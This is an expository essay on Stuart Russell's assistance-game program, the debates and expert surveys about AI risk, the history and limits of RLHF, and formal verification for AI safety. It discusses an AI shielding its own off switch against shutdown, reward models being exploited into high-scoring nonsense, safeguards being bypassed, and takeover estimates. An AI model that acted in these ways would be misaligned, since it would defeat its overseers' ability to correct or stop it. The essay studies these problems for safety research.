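The safeguards are the most important of these. If the designers subtract 1,000 for harming a person, the robot will not press the button for a gain of 0.01. But suppose it could put a barrier around its own off switch without losing any reward. The barrier harms nobody, so the penalty does not apply, and the robot still gains 0.01. Zador had suggested a force field around the switch as a harmless alternative to killing people, and Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to avoid. LeCun's point about the finished errand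 is limited in a similar way, because a robot that makes coffee every morning is never finished.

Russell's example refutes the claim that a machine will protect itself only if it has a built-in drive to do so. It doesn't show how often self-protection would be worthwhile for real machines, and Zador was right that this depends on what they would lose by resisting. Researchers have since tested language models directly for this behavior.

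The participants agreed more about objectives than the tone of the thread suggests. LeCun wanted people to be able to correct a machine's objective and to train parts of it easily through simple interaction, much as parents teach children. This overlaps with Russell's idea of information flowing from people to machines at run-time. But LeCun's machine is certain of its current objective, so it has no reason of its own to accept an update. He relied on its handlers' power to modify it, which he thought would make machines much easier to control than people or companies.

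Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, also partly agreed with Russell. She called value alignment a research challenge and asked why anyone would build machines without it. Russell replied that the field does so all the time, because its textbooks assume a fixed and known objective.

Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, suggested that LeCun and Zador might disagree with Russell because they were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing misaligned values, while Russell was unwilling to accept the remaining risk. Bengio was also the only participant who praised Russell's remedy. He liked that Russell considered uncertainty as well as the objective, so that a machine would avoid actions that might hurt people.

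LeCun's final argument was that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance, and the systems then did their task without further regard to the objective. Until someone had even the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he said, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". His account of AI systems was fair for most of those in 2019, but it does not describe the agents that companies sell in 2026.

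### Would a superintelligence have common sense?

*Human Compatible* appeared that October. Newspaper reviewers mostly admired it, although James McConnachie wrote in *The Times* that its technical parts were too difficult and its philosophical parts too easy. Two reviewers with a professional interest in AI were much less convinced.

David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed the book for *Nature* and thought Russell had failed to show that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. He cited a thought experiment in which a robot told to deacidify the oceans asphyxiates humanity in the process, and said he struggled to identify any intelligence in it.

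Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how people and machines form concepts, developed the same objection in *The New York Times*. She doubted that a machine could be more general and flexible than a human mind while keeping the speed, precision and programmability of a computer. She argued that human intelligence is closely tied to common sense, values and social judgment, and that general intelligence cannot exist without them. In her view, a machine that could outwit all of humanity would therefore also understand that people who ask for cleaner oceans do not want to suffocate.

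Russell can accept that a machine would understand what people want, because his argument concerns what the machine is trying to do. A machine can know exactly what people would prefer and still choose its actions by some other measure. In the Facebook thread, he gave the example of fossil-fuel companies. Their employees presumably had as much common sense as anyone else, yet he said the companies had anticipated global warming five decades earlier and still campaigned to keep burning carbon because their objective was profit.

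The disagreement is partly about the word "intelligent". A robot that achieves its objective by terrible means is intelligent by Russell's definition but not by Mitchell's or Leslie's. A system good enough at chemistry to alter the oceans could do great harm under either definition. Mitchell also makes a stronger, empirical claim that machines will not become that competent without also developing judgment. If she is right, machines should get better at respecting what people leave unsaid as they become more capable, even if designers don't aim for it. Russell wants similar behavior, a machine that interprets an instruction in light of everything else people care about, but he thinks engineers have to build it in.

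Rohin Shah, who studied for his doctorate at CHAI and later joined Google DeepMind, devoted an issue of his *Alignment Newsletter* to Russell's book. In an interview with AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, he estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would turn out safe without extra work by people concerned with the long-term future, largely because he expected developers to fix problems as they met them. He still took Russell's proposed solution seriously as engineering, and in 2020 he, Russell and other colleagues argued that assistance games have advantages over learning a reward first and optimizing it afterwards.

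### Too far away, or a distraction

Other sceptics accepted that superintelligent machines might be dangerous but thought it far too early to work on the problem. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

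In 2016, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, used a poll to support the argument that superintelligence was far off. Of the 80 fellows of the main American AI society who replied, 92.5% thought it was more than 25 years away or would never come. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered that the poll had asked when such machines would arrive, which is little evidence of whether they would be dangerous.

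Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought people wrongly infer broad competence from a machine's performance on one task. He also argued that superintelligence would not arrive as a surprise, because somewhat less intelligent and less hostile machines would come long before any that wanted to get rid of us, and people would adapt as they went. This is the most practical of the arguments from distance, because it predicts a period in which to learn from mistakes. Russell's reply to LeCun about Facebook applies here too. Facebook's designers learned that clicks were the wrong objective only after using that objective on billions of people.

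*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) includes an academic AI researcher's memory of a meeting less than a decade earlier, where a young woman sat down and immediately asked when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. Academics disliked such questions and were reluctant to speculate because earlier researchers had promised far too much, and the resulting "AI winters" had damaged the field's reputation. They learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions. According to the same passage, so many capabilities now exist that not much speculation is needed.

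Other critics would put present harms first, no matter how near the future ones are. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* summarizes a *Nature* editorial that listed biased decisions, lost jobs and autocrats' use of facial recognition as present harms, and called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Zador made a similar point about killer robots in the Facebook thread.

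Russell answers that many present harms have the same cause as the future ones. He cites the case of Jacky Alciné, a software developer who found in 2015 that Google's photo software had labeled him and a friend as gorillas. A system trained to minimize its total number of errors treats that mistake as no worse than confusing two breeds of dog, because its objective omits how much some errors hurt people.

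This works for the photo software but much less well for facial recognition, which harms dissidents because it does what its owner wants. LeCun now worries about this second kind of problem. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will mediate everything people read and hear. Russell's first principle does count the preferences of everyone affected, but a company or government that wants control has little incentive to build a machine that way.

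### What researchers told the surveys

Prominent people on either side may not represent the field. The best evidence of what other researchers think comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed authors at leading machine-learning venues four times. It presented Russell's argument to them by quoting the 2014 essay that includes the remark about unconstrained variables. The quoted passage claims that a machine's utility function may not match human values, that a capable system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources in order to complete its task, and that optimizing an incomplete objective often pushes whatever it omits to extremes, as in the story of King Midas.

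In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 1,322 researchers answered the question "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?"

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 9% |
| Yes, a moderately important problem | 32% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 13% |

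Of the respondents, 86% thought the alignment problem was at least moderately important, compared with about 70% in 2016. 57% said it was harder than other problems in AI, and 13% said it was easier. About 31% considered working on it now more valuable than working on other problems, 30% considered it less valuable, and the rest considered it about the same.

These answers show that researchers widely accept the problem, though in a fairly weak sense. Even LeCun could have answered "yes", since he agreed in 2019 that designing good objectives is hard and denied only that mistakes were likely to threaten humanity's existence. The survey is no evidence that researchers accept Russell's remedy, because its follow-up questions covered how valuable and how hard the work is, but not whether machines should be uncertain about human preferences.

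The four waves can also be compared over time. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the safety research figures for the first two, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest.

| When AI Impacts asked | Respondents | Response rate | Median probability of human extinction or similar | Want society to prioritize AI safety research more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
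| 2016 | 352 | 21% | not asked | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 72% |

AI Impacts published the last wave of its survey in September 2026, but the answers predate most of the systems that alarmed people that summer. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Respondents disagreed about what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster one and 34% a slower one.

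Respondents in the same wave also rated their concern about particular scenarios over the next thirty years. A powerful AI with badly set goals, which is almost exactly Russell's problem, was a substantial or extreme concern for 46%, while 83% were as concerned about false information such as deepfakes. Portfolio also cites a different study of over 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. The results are compatible, because a person can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

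Later, smaller studies had similar results. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three types of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, ahead of the centralization of power and disinformation, while "dangerous capabilities" got 21.6%. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of the 25 leading researchers interviewed called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the frontier labs.

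In an October 2026 poll, Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether a self-improving system could be a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not plausible at all. With only 103 respondents, the first figure could easily be off by nine points by chance.

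### How far to trust the figures

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 15% of the invited researchers replied, and 86% of those thought Russell's argument important. If the researchers who did not reply were half as likely to think so, at 43%, the share among everyone invited would be about 49%.

No evidence shows that the gap is nearly that large. AI Impacts paid respondents $50, which should have attracted some people with no special interest in the topic, and Korzekwa and co-authors found in the journal version of the study that most groups responded at similar rates. Authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, but those who did were about as worried as the rest. Researchers with at least twenty years in their field were less worried: 48% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents. These checks cover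 only career and citations, so they cannot show whether people who worry about AI are more willing to fill in a survey about it.

The sample also probably contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Interviews with company researchers do not make up for this well. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports in Czech on twelve such interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and says that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

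The wording of a survey question can affect the results even more than who replies. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The first group gave even odds by 2047 and the second by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same.

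The questions about extinction have a similar inconsistency. In 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% probability that AI advances would cause extinction or something comparable. The median was 10% when the question specified that this would happen through human inability to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to occur, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, so the group was inconsistent but the individuals were not necessarily. AI Impacts' *FAQ* emphasizes instead that four versions of the question all got similar answers, with medians of 5% or 10%. That is a good reason to believe that many researchers take the risk seriously, but not to treat the doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 as a precise measurement.

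A better survey would invite perhaps a thousand randomly chosen authors and pay them enough for most to reply. It would ask about each of Russell's three claims separately, and then whether uncertainty about preferences would make a capable machine safer than a fixed objective that its developers can update. Separate answers would show how many researchers think the danger is real and how many of them also accept the proposed solution.

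### Who changed position after 2022

Hinton's change of mind is the best known. He left Google in 2023, saying he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade, at 10%. The progress of AI systems changed his mind, and it also made the argument that such machines were too distant to worry about much weaker. He did not adopt Russell's remedy, and in 2025 he proposed giving machines something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. This resembles Russell's first principle, since the machine would work for people's good, but it lacks the second, uncertainty about what people want, which would give the machine a reason to let them overrule it.

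Paul Christiano had worked on alignment for years and was never a sceptic, but he now thinks the danger could arrive much sooner than he previously estimated. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and thinks an attempt could come as early as next year. He calls for transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and probably a slowdown now.

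LeCun and Mitchell did not change their views. In a public debate in Toronto in 2023, they argued against the claim that AI poses an existential threat, while Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended it.

Bengio came closest to accepting both halves of Russell's case. In 2019 he thought machines that could foil human control were probably not near. After ChatGPT's release, he signed the open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems and turned his own research to safety. His proposed "Scientist AI" considers many possible explanations of the world, including what would count as harm, and can block another system's action if a plausible explanation predicts that the action is dangerous. He had praised much the same use of uncertainty on Facebook when discussing Russell's work. But Bengio would build a machine that has no goals of its own and makes predictions for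 others to act on, whereas Russell wants one that acts on people's behalf and asks when it is unsure.

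## From assistance games to reward modelling and RLHF at industry labs

While academics argued about whether Russell's worry was realistic, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind faced a smaller version of his problem. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knew how to write one for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. They decided to learn the reward from people's judgments instead. The resulting method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the usual way to turn a language model into a chatbot. RLHF resembles Russell's third principle closely enough that one could count it as his program's great success in industry. Whether it deserves that credit depends on where the method came from and how much of the three principles it contains.

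### The practitioners' case

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) is a full early statement of the labs' position, which rests on two assumptions. The first is that machines can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people learn each other's intentions, and neural networks can already handle fuzzy concepts such as the difference between a cat and a dog. The second is that, for many tasks, people can judge a result more easily than they can produce it, as when someone who cannot do a backflip recognizes a good one.

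"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) aimed for enough trust to say confidently that new systems are more aligned than current ones, rather than for proof. It pointed out that physicists got people to the moon without unifying gravity with the other forces. For work that is too hard for people to judge unaided, it proposed training assistants to help them judge it. If a machine writes a fantasy novel, for example, other machines could summarize the plot and check the prose, so the user need not read every page. The paper left open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate.

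The best early evidence for this position came from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. On tasks that required keeping to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

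Ouyang and colleagues argued that researchers should improve the systems they have and learn what works from experience with real customers. They conceded that this approach does not address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Their argument is much like LeCun's case for revising objectives as faults appear. It is supported by far better data, but it also depends on people still being able to retrain the machine.

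### How RLHF works

OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model was the starting point for RLHF, which has three steps.

The contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same request. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

**Fit a reward model.** A second network gives each answer a score *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used since 1952, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

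P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted probability that the contractor chooses A is 0.73. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the contractor chose A and 1.31 if she chose B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability, because only the difference between the scores matters.

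Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used this formula for their "noisily rational" person in the off-switch game. But both groups took it from much older work on human choice, so the shared formula is not evidence that either borrowed from the other.

**Optimize against the reward model.** The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To keep the language model from drifting too far from the starting model, the quantity it maximizes is, on average,

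*r* − *λ* × ln(new probability of the answer / starting probability)

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the only possible answers are A and B above, and the starting model gives each half the time. With *λ* = 1, the best policy is to give A 73% of the time. With *λ* = 0.2 it gives A more than 99% of the time, and with no penalty it always does.

The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared. Casper, Davies and colleagues note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that without it, language models often learn to write nonsense that scores well. Developers can also repeat the cycle with comparisons of the new model's answers, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of answers from models trained only to imitate the contractors.

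### Where the method came from

Ng and Russell's 2000 paper showed how to infer a reward from an expert's behavior. Other researchers asked people to judge a machine's behavior instead. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published TAMER in 2009, a method in which a trainer rates individual actions and the machine picks the action it predicts she will rate highest. In 2011 and 2012, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had machines learn from comparisons between whole attempts at a task. The first assistance game appeared in 2016, so the core technique of RLHF is older than Russell's program.

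*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the technique work with large neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks, without access to the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. For an Atari game, human labor cost about $36 and computing about $25.

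They cited Russell and his collaborators for three purposes:

- An article Russell wrote for *Scientific American* in 2016 appears, beside works by Bostrom and others, as a source of the concern that machines' objectives may not match people's values.
- Ng and Russell's paper stands for an approach that did not suit their problem. It needs a demonstration, and a person cannot easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and an inhuman shape.
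- They wrote that their work "could also be seen" as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person may only state preferences.

Christiano and colleagues credited their algorithm's basic approach to Akrour's group and its way of asking for feedback to a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), an overview of the field, also presents the 2017 work as an extension of earlier preference-based methods. It adds that these methods, like IRL, try to infer a hidden human reward function, but from different evidence.

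Leike and colleagues' paper has the closest link to the program. They treated IRL as one kind of reward modeling and found two faults with it. The first is that many reward functions fit the same behavior, and the second is that demonstrating what you want is a clumsy way to communicate it. It is much easier to say that you want coffee at eight every morning than to make it yourself several days in a row. They presented the assistance game as a response to the second fault and adopted two of its insights: a machine can work towards a reward function it has to discover, and much of the difficulty is in finding efficient ways for people to tell it what they want. They also cited the off-switch game as an example of the problems they hoped to solve, and *Inverse Reward Design* as one way for people to communicate with a machine. They cited the obedience paper by Milli and colleagues only on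 the question of when a machine should disobey, which they set aside.

They did not adopt the assistance game as a method. Like MIRI's theorists, they objected that it replaces the problem of specifying a reward with the problem of specifying a prior. They also objected that the person in the game can observe her own reward function, so she could simply give it to the machine. The second objection is fair as a description of the mathematics. But the program needs only a person who can tell whether a proposed action is good for her, even if she could never write out her utility function, and the labs rely on the same ability when they ask people to judge results.

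By 2022 the direct citations had stopped. Ouyang and colleagues cite Bostrom, Gabriel and the *Corrigibility* paper by Soares and colleagues, but nothing by Russell or Hadfield-Menell. Engineers tend to cite only the work they build on directly, so the program may still have influenced them indirectly, through the papers of 2017 and 2018.

### The people who moved

Researchers carried the method from one lab paper to the next. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike worked on both the 2017 paper and InstructGPT, and Leike was first author of the 2018 paper. None of the 2017 paper's six authors came from CHAI. Christiano received his doctorate from Berkeley in 2017, but his adviser was the theorist Umesh Vazirani and his thesis was about online learning. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led its language model alignment team.

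Pieter Abbeel, one of the four researchers who formulated the first assistance game, worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017 while he was also a professor at Berkeley. The better-known moves to industry labs came later. Rohin Shah finished his doctorate in 2020 and then joined DeepMind as an alignment research scientist. Anca Dragan, another of the four, joined Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead its work on AI safety and alignment. Shah and Dragan could shape DeepMind's later work, but they could not have introduced it to a method that its own researchers had helped to publish in 2017.

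RLHF and the assistance game therefore seem to share an origin in the old idea that people's choices reveal what they want. Casper and colleagues trace RLHF to the economic theory of revealed preference, and IRL fits the same description. Calling the two parallel inventions would overstate their independence, since the lab researchers knew the assistance game and in 2018 named it as part of their motivation. Showing that RLHF came directly from the assistance game would require evidence that the program changed the method's design. Drafts and correspondence from 2016 and 2017 could provide it, if they showed that Christiano or his co-authors did something differently because of the assistance game.

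### What RLHF kept and dropped

| Russell's principle | What RLHF kept | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences | People's judgments replace a reward function that engineers write by hand | The reward predicts which answers raters will prefer, and ignores most of the people an answer affects |
| The machine is initially uncertain what they are | Developers can collect new comparisons and fit a new reward model | During optimization, each answer has a single score |
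| Human behavior is the ultimate source of information | Rankings and example answers are human behavior | The reward model learns from little else that people do |

Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of their contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who were following OpenAI's written instructions. They did not claim that these were the right people to ask. The contractors also judged single answers, while Russell's first principle concerns preferences over complete futures.

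RLHF comes closer to the third principle. The base model has read a vast amount of human writing, which is behavior in Russell's broad sense, and a chatbot can use a customer's message as evidence of what she wants. A practitioner could reasonably call this the run-time flow of information from people to a machine that Russell asked for. However, the writing enters mainly through the starting model. Casper and colleagues mention a mathematical result that the drift penalty makes RLHF a form of Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior. That prior is over possible answers rather than over possible human preferences, as Russell's is.

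RLHF departs most from the second principle, that the machine should be uncertain about human preferences. Christiano and colleagues did represent uncertainty about the reward. They trained several reward predictors on different samples of the comparisons and showed people the clips on which the predictors disagreed most. This method was crude and made results worse on some tasks. More importantly, the agent being trained did not use the disagreement, because it maximized the predictors' average. InstructGPT used a single reward model. In both cases the optimizer works with one fixed number per output, like the car that drove at medium speed because its designers had averaged its passengers' wishes in advance.

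Suppose an assistant is deciding whether to delete a user's old photos. Three equally credible reward predictors score deletion at 4, 4 and −5, and keeping the photos scores 0. The average for deletion is 1, so training favors deletion. A machine that kept the three possibilities separate could ask the user first. If she answers correctly, it would delete the photos in the first two cases and keep them in the third, for an average of (4 + 4 + 0) / 3, or about 2.7. The machine should therefore ask unless her annoyance at the question would reduce the reward by more than about 1.7.

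RLHF can still produce a model that asks clarifying questions. If raters prefer these questions to guesses, the reward model will score them highly and the language model will learn to ask them. But it will ask them in situations that resemble the ones raters saw, whether or not the user's intent is unclear. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar problem with hedging. They had told contractors to reward humility, and they suspected this was partly why InstructGPT did not give a definite answer about what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed.

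The practitioners' best reply is that doubt returns between rounds of training, when people review the results and correct the reward model. The 2017 experiments support this. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, a machine playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented such failures. These corrections depend on people, though, and the machine's own objective gives it no reason to accept them.

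Benavoli and colleagues find that only an uncertain machine defers to an imperfect person. They conclude that, to keep machines under human control, designers must abandon the single predictions that standard neural networks make. The result is about machines that maximize expected utility, and it is unclear how well that describes a language model after RLHF.

The labs dropped uncertainty even though they saw value in it. Leike and colleagues wanted a reward model that would estimate its own uncertainty, so that a machine could defer to a person or act cautiously in unfamiliar situations. But they judged that deep learning could not yet provide reliable enough estimates.

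An experiment could measure how much the labs lost by dropping the second principle. Researchers could train two assistants from the same comparisons, one on the average of several reward models and the other on all of them separately, with the option of asking the user questions at a small penalty, and then test both on requests where the reward models disagree. If the second assistant made far fewer serious mistakes without asking too many questions, the labs would have dropped something valuable. If the two did equally well, practitioners would have good grounds for saying they can do without the principle, at least for systems like these.

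### The critique of 2023 and how training has changed

Members of the program were among RLHF's most thorough critics. The 32 authors of the 2023 paper by Casper and colleagues include Dragan and Hadfield-Menell. They separated problems that better RLHF could solve from "fundamental" ones that would need another method or additional safeguards. Several of the fundamental problems are about the people who give the feedback:

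- Comparisons do not show how much better one answer is. Suppose answers of type A are always worth 1, while those of type B are worth 10, but raters recognize this only 40% of the time and otherwise think they are worth nothing. Raters will prefer A in 60% of comparisons, although even by their own ratings B is worth 4 on average.
- People judge difficult work badly. In one experiment, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries that a model had written.
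- People disagree. In the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, raters agreed with each other or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time. A single reward model treats the rest as noise, so the majority wins.

The remaining problems would arise even with good feedback. Many reward models fit the same comparisons, and some of them score unfamiliar answers wrongly. Strong optimization then finds those answers. Casper and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete objectives on this point. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a related fault, which is that current methods often learn what correlates with people's approval instead of what causes it.

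Some of these criticisms also apply to assistance games, because they rely on the choices of people who make mistakes and disagree. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that many of the problems are not specific to RLHF. They recommended keeping it as one of several safety measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

The form of the feedback can also discard information that a cautious machine could use. Benavoli and colleagues object that language model developers usually make raters choose between two answers even when the raters cannot compare them. The 2017 interface let people say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them, but Christiano and colleagues left the second kind of response out of the training data.

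Labs have since changed much of what the 2023 critique described. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers one approach, in which an existing AI system supplies the preferences in place of human raters. In a version Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers according to a written list of principles that the company calls a constitution. This costs less than human rating and makes the standard public, but the machine now learns what people want through a document and another model's interpretation of it.

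In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models. It asks them to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight of AI, partly because training might have given them mistaken values without anyone noticing. Carey made a similar argument against relying on assistance games for shutdown. In the terms of that dispute, Anthropic asks for deference separately rather than relying on uncertainty about preferences to produce it.

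The other large change was a return to rewards that a computer can check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose reasoning it had trained largely by checking whether mathematical answers were correct and programs passed their tests. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this training because it expected the language model to exploit them, though it still used them to make the finished system helpful and harmless. Other labs trained their reasoning models and coding agents in similar ways.

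Automatic checks avoid the problem that people judge difficult work badly, at least where a reliable test exists. But a set of tests is an objective specified in advance, so this part of training follows the standard model. Russell accepts the standard model for tasks where people can specify everything that matters, and a mathematical problem with a known answer is one of them. A coding agent with access to a company's computers is a harder case because it can delete files and change settings that its tests don't cover.

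## What formal proof can guarantee about a real system

A proof can cover infinitely many cases, whereas a coding agent's tests cover only the cases someone thought to write down. Russell raised hopes of that kind of assurance by calling his program "provably beneficial", but how much assurance a proof would give depends on what it is about.

Take a machine that dispenses a patient's painkillers at home. Its makers might claim any of these things:

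- An ideal dispenser that serves the patient's preferences, and is unsure what they are, leaves her no worse off on average. This is a theorem about a model.
- The code in this dispenser never releases more than four tablets in 24 hours, whatever buttons anyone presses. This is a verified property of a program.
- Dispensers of this type poison fewer than one patient in a million each year. This is a bound on harm in the world.

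No claim on the list implies the next. The theorem does not apply to code that works differently from the ideal dispenser, and a dispenser whose code counts to four correctly can still poison a patient if a pharmacist loads the wrong tablets.

The program's central theorems, including the off-switch theorem, are about models. In Russell's 2020 slides, the line "Theorem: Robot is provably beneficial" comes after the condition that the robot "solves a formally defined assistance game".

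### When people are better off with the machine

The program's most general result is that people are, on average, at least as well off with a machine that solves an assistance game as without it. In his *Daedalus* essay, Russell adds that this holds under certain assumptions about the "support and bias" of the machine's prior. The support is the set of preferences to which the prior gives any probability, and bias is a systematic lean towards some of them.

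Suppose the dispenser can wake the patient at three in the morning for a dose. Waking her is worth 6 if she wants steady pain relief and −10 if she would rather sleep, while letting her sleep is worth 0. The dispenser cannot ask which she prefers, because asking would wake her. If it assigns an 80% probability to her wanting relief, waking her has an expected value of 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, so it wakes her. At 50%, the expected value is −2, so it lets her sleep. A machine that maximizes the patient's expected utility and can always do nothing never picks an action it expects to be worse than doing nothing.

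But its expectations can be wrong. If only half of all patients want relief at that hour, a dispenser with the 80% prior still wakes everyone, and patients lose an average of 2 each. If its designers had ruled out a preference for sleep, it would never correct the mistake, like the car whose designers ruled out carsickness. The result holds only on average, so even with an accurate prior, one patient in five loses 10.

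Russell warns in *Human Compatible* that a theorem protects people only as far as its assumptions hold in reality. One large assumption is that the machine solves the game. Nobody can compute an exact solution for anything as complicated as a household, so a real machine would approximate one, and the theorem does not limit how much worse the results might be.

### Correct proofs about the wrong object

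Cryptographers learned early that a proof guarantees security only under its assumptions. Their proofs usually assume that an attacker sees only messages, but in the late 1990s Paul Kocher and his colleagues recovered secret keys from smart cards by measuring how much power the chips drew. If a chip does an extra multiplication for every 1 in the key and none for a 0, a graph of its power use reveals the key. Such an attack does not invalidate the mathematics of the cipher, which does not model power use.

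Verified software has the same weakness. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that attackers have hacked some formally verified systems by compromising the hardware they run on.

A proof about a spacecraft's software can leave most of the mission's risk in place. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to rule out internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this did not rule out a short circuit or guarantee a safe landing. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software. Since about half of all Mars missions have failed, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only to about 40%.

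*Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the software framework that carries out an AI agent's actions. The proof holds whatever the underlying model's goals are, which is useful when nobody understands the model. It could establish, for instance, that an assistant never emails anyone outside the company. It doesn't cover timing, side channels such as power use, or hardware behavior. It also cannot establish that the assistant tells its user the truth, because truthfulness depends on what the words mean.

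### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a way to derive bounds on harm from proofs. Its 17 authors include Russell, Bengio and Tegmark. They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence. As an example, they note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A "guaranteed safe" system needs three parts.

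A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the machine's outputs affect its surroundings, including the uncertainty in that description. Engineers have built such models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving systems. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that building them by hand may be impossible for systems that interact directly with people or the world economy. They suggest using AI to write models that experts can inspect.

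A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. Engineers routinely write them for collision avoidance and medical-device software. "Never give harmful advice" is far harder to formalize, because the harm depends on who reads the advice and what they do with it. The most ambitious specification on the paper's scale would encode everything people might want in every context, which Russell says people cannot do.

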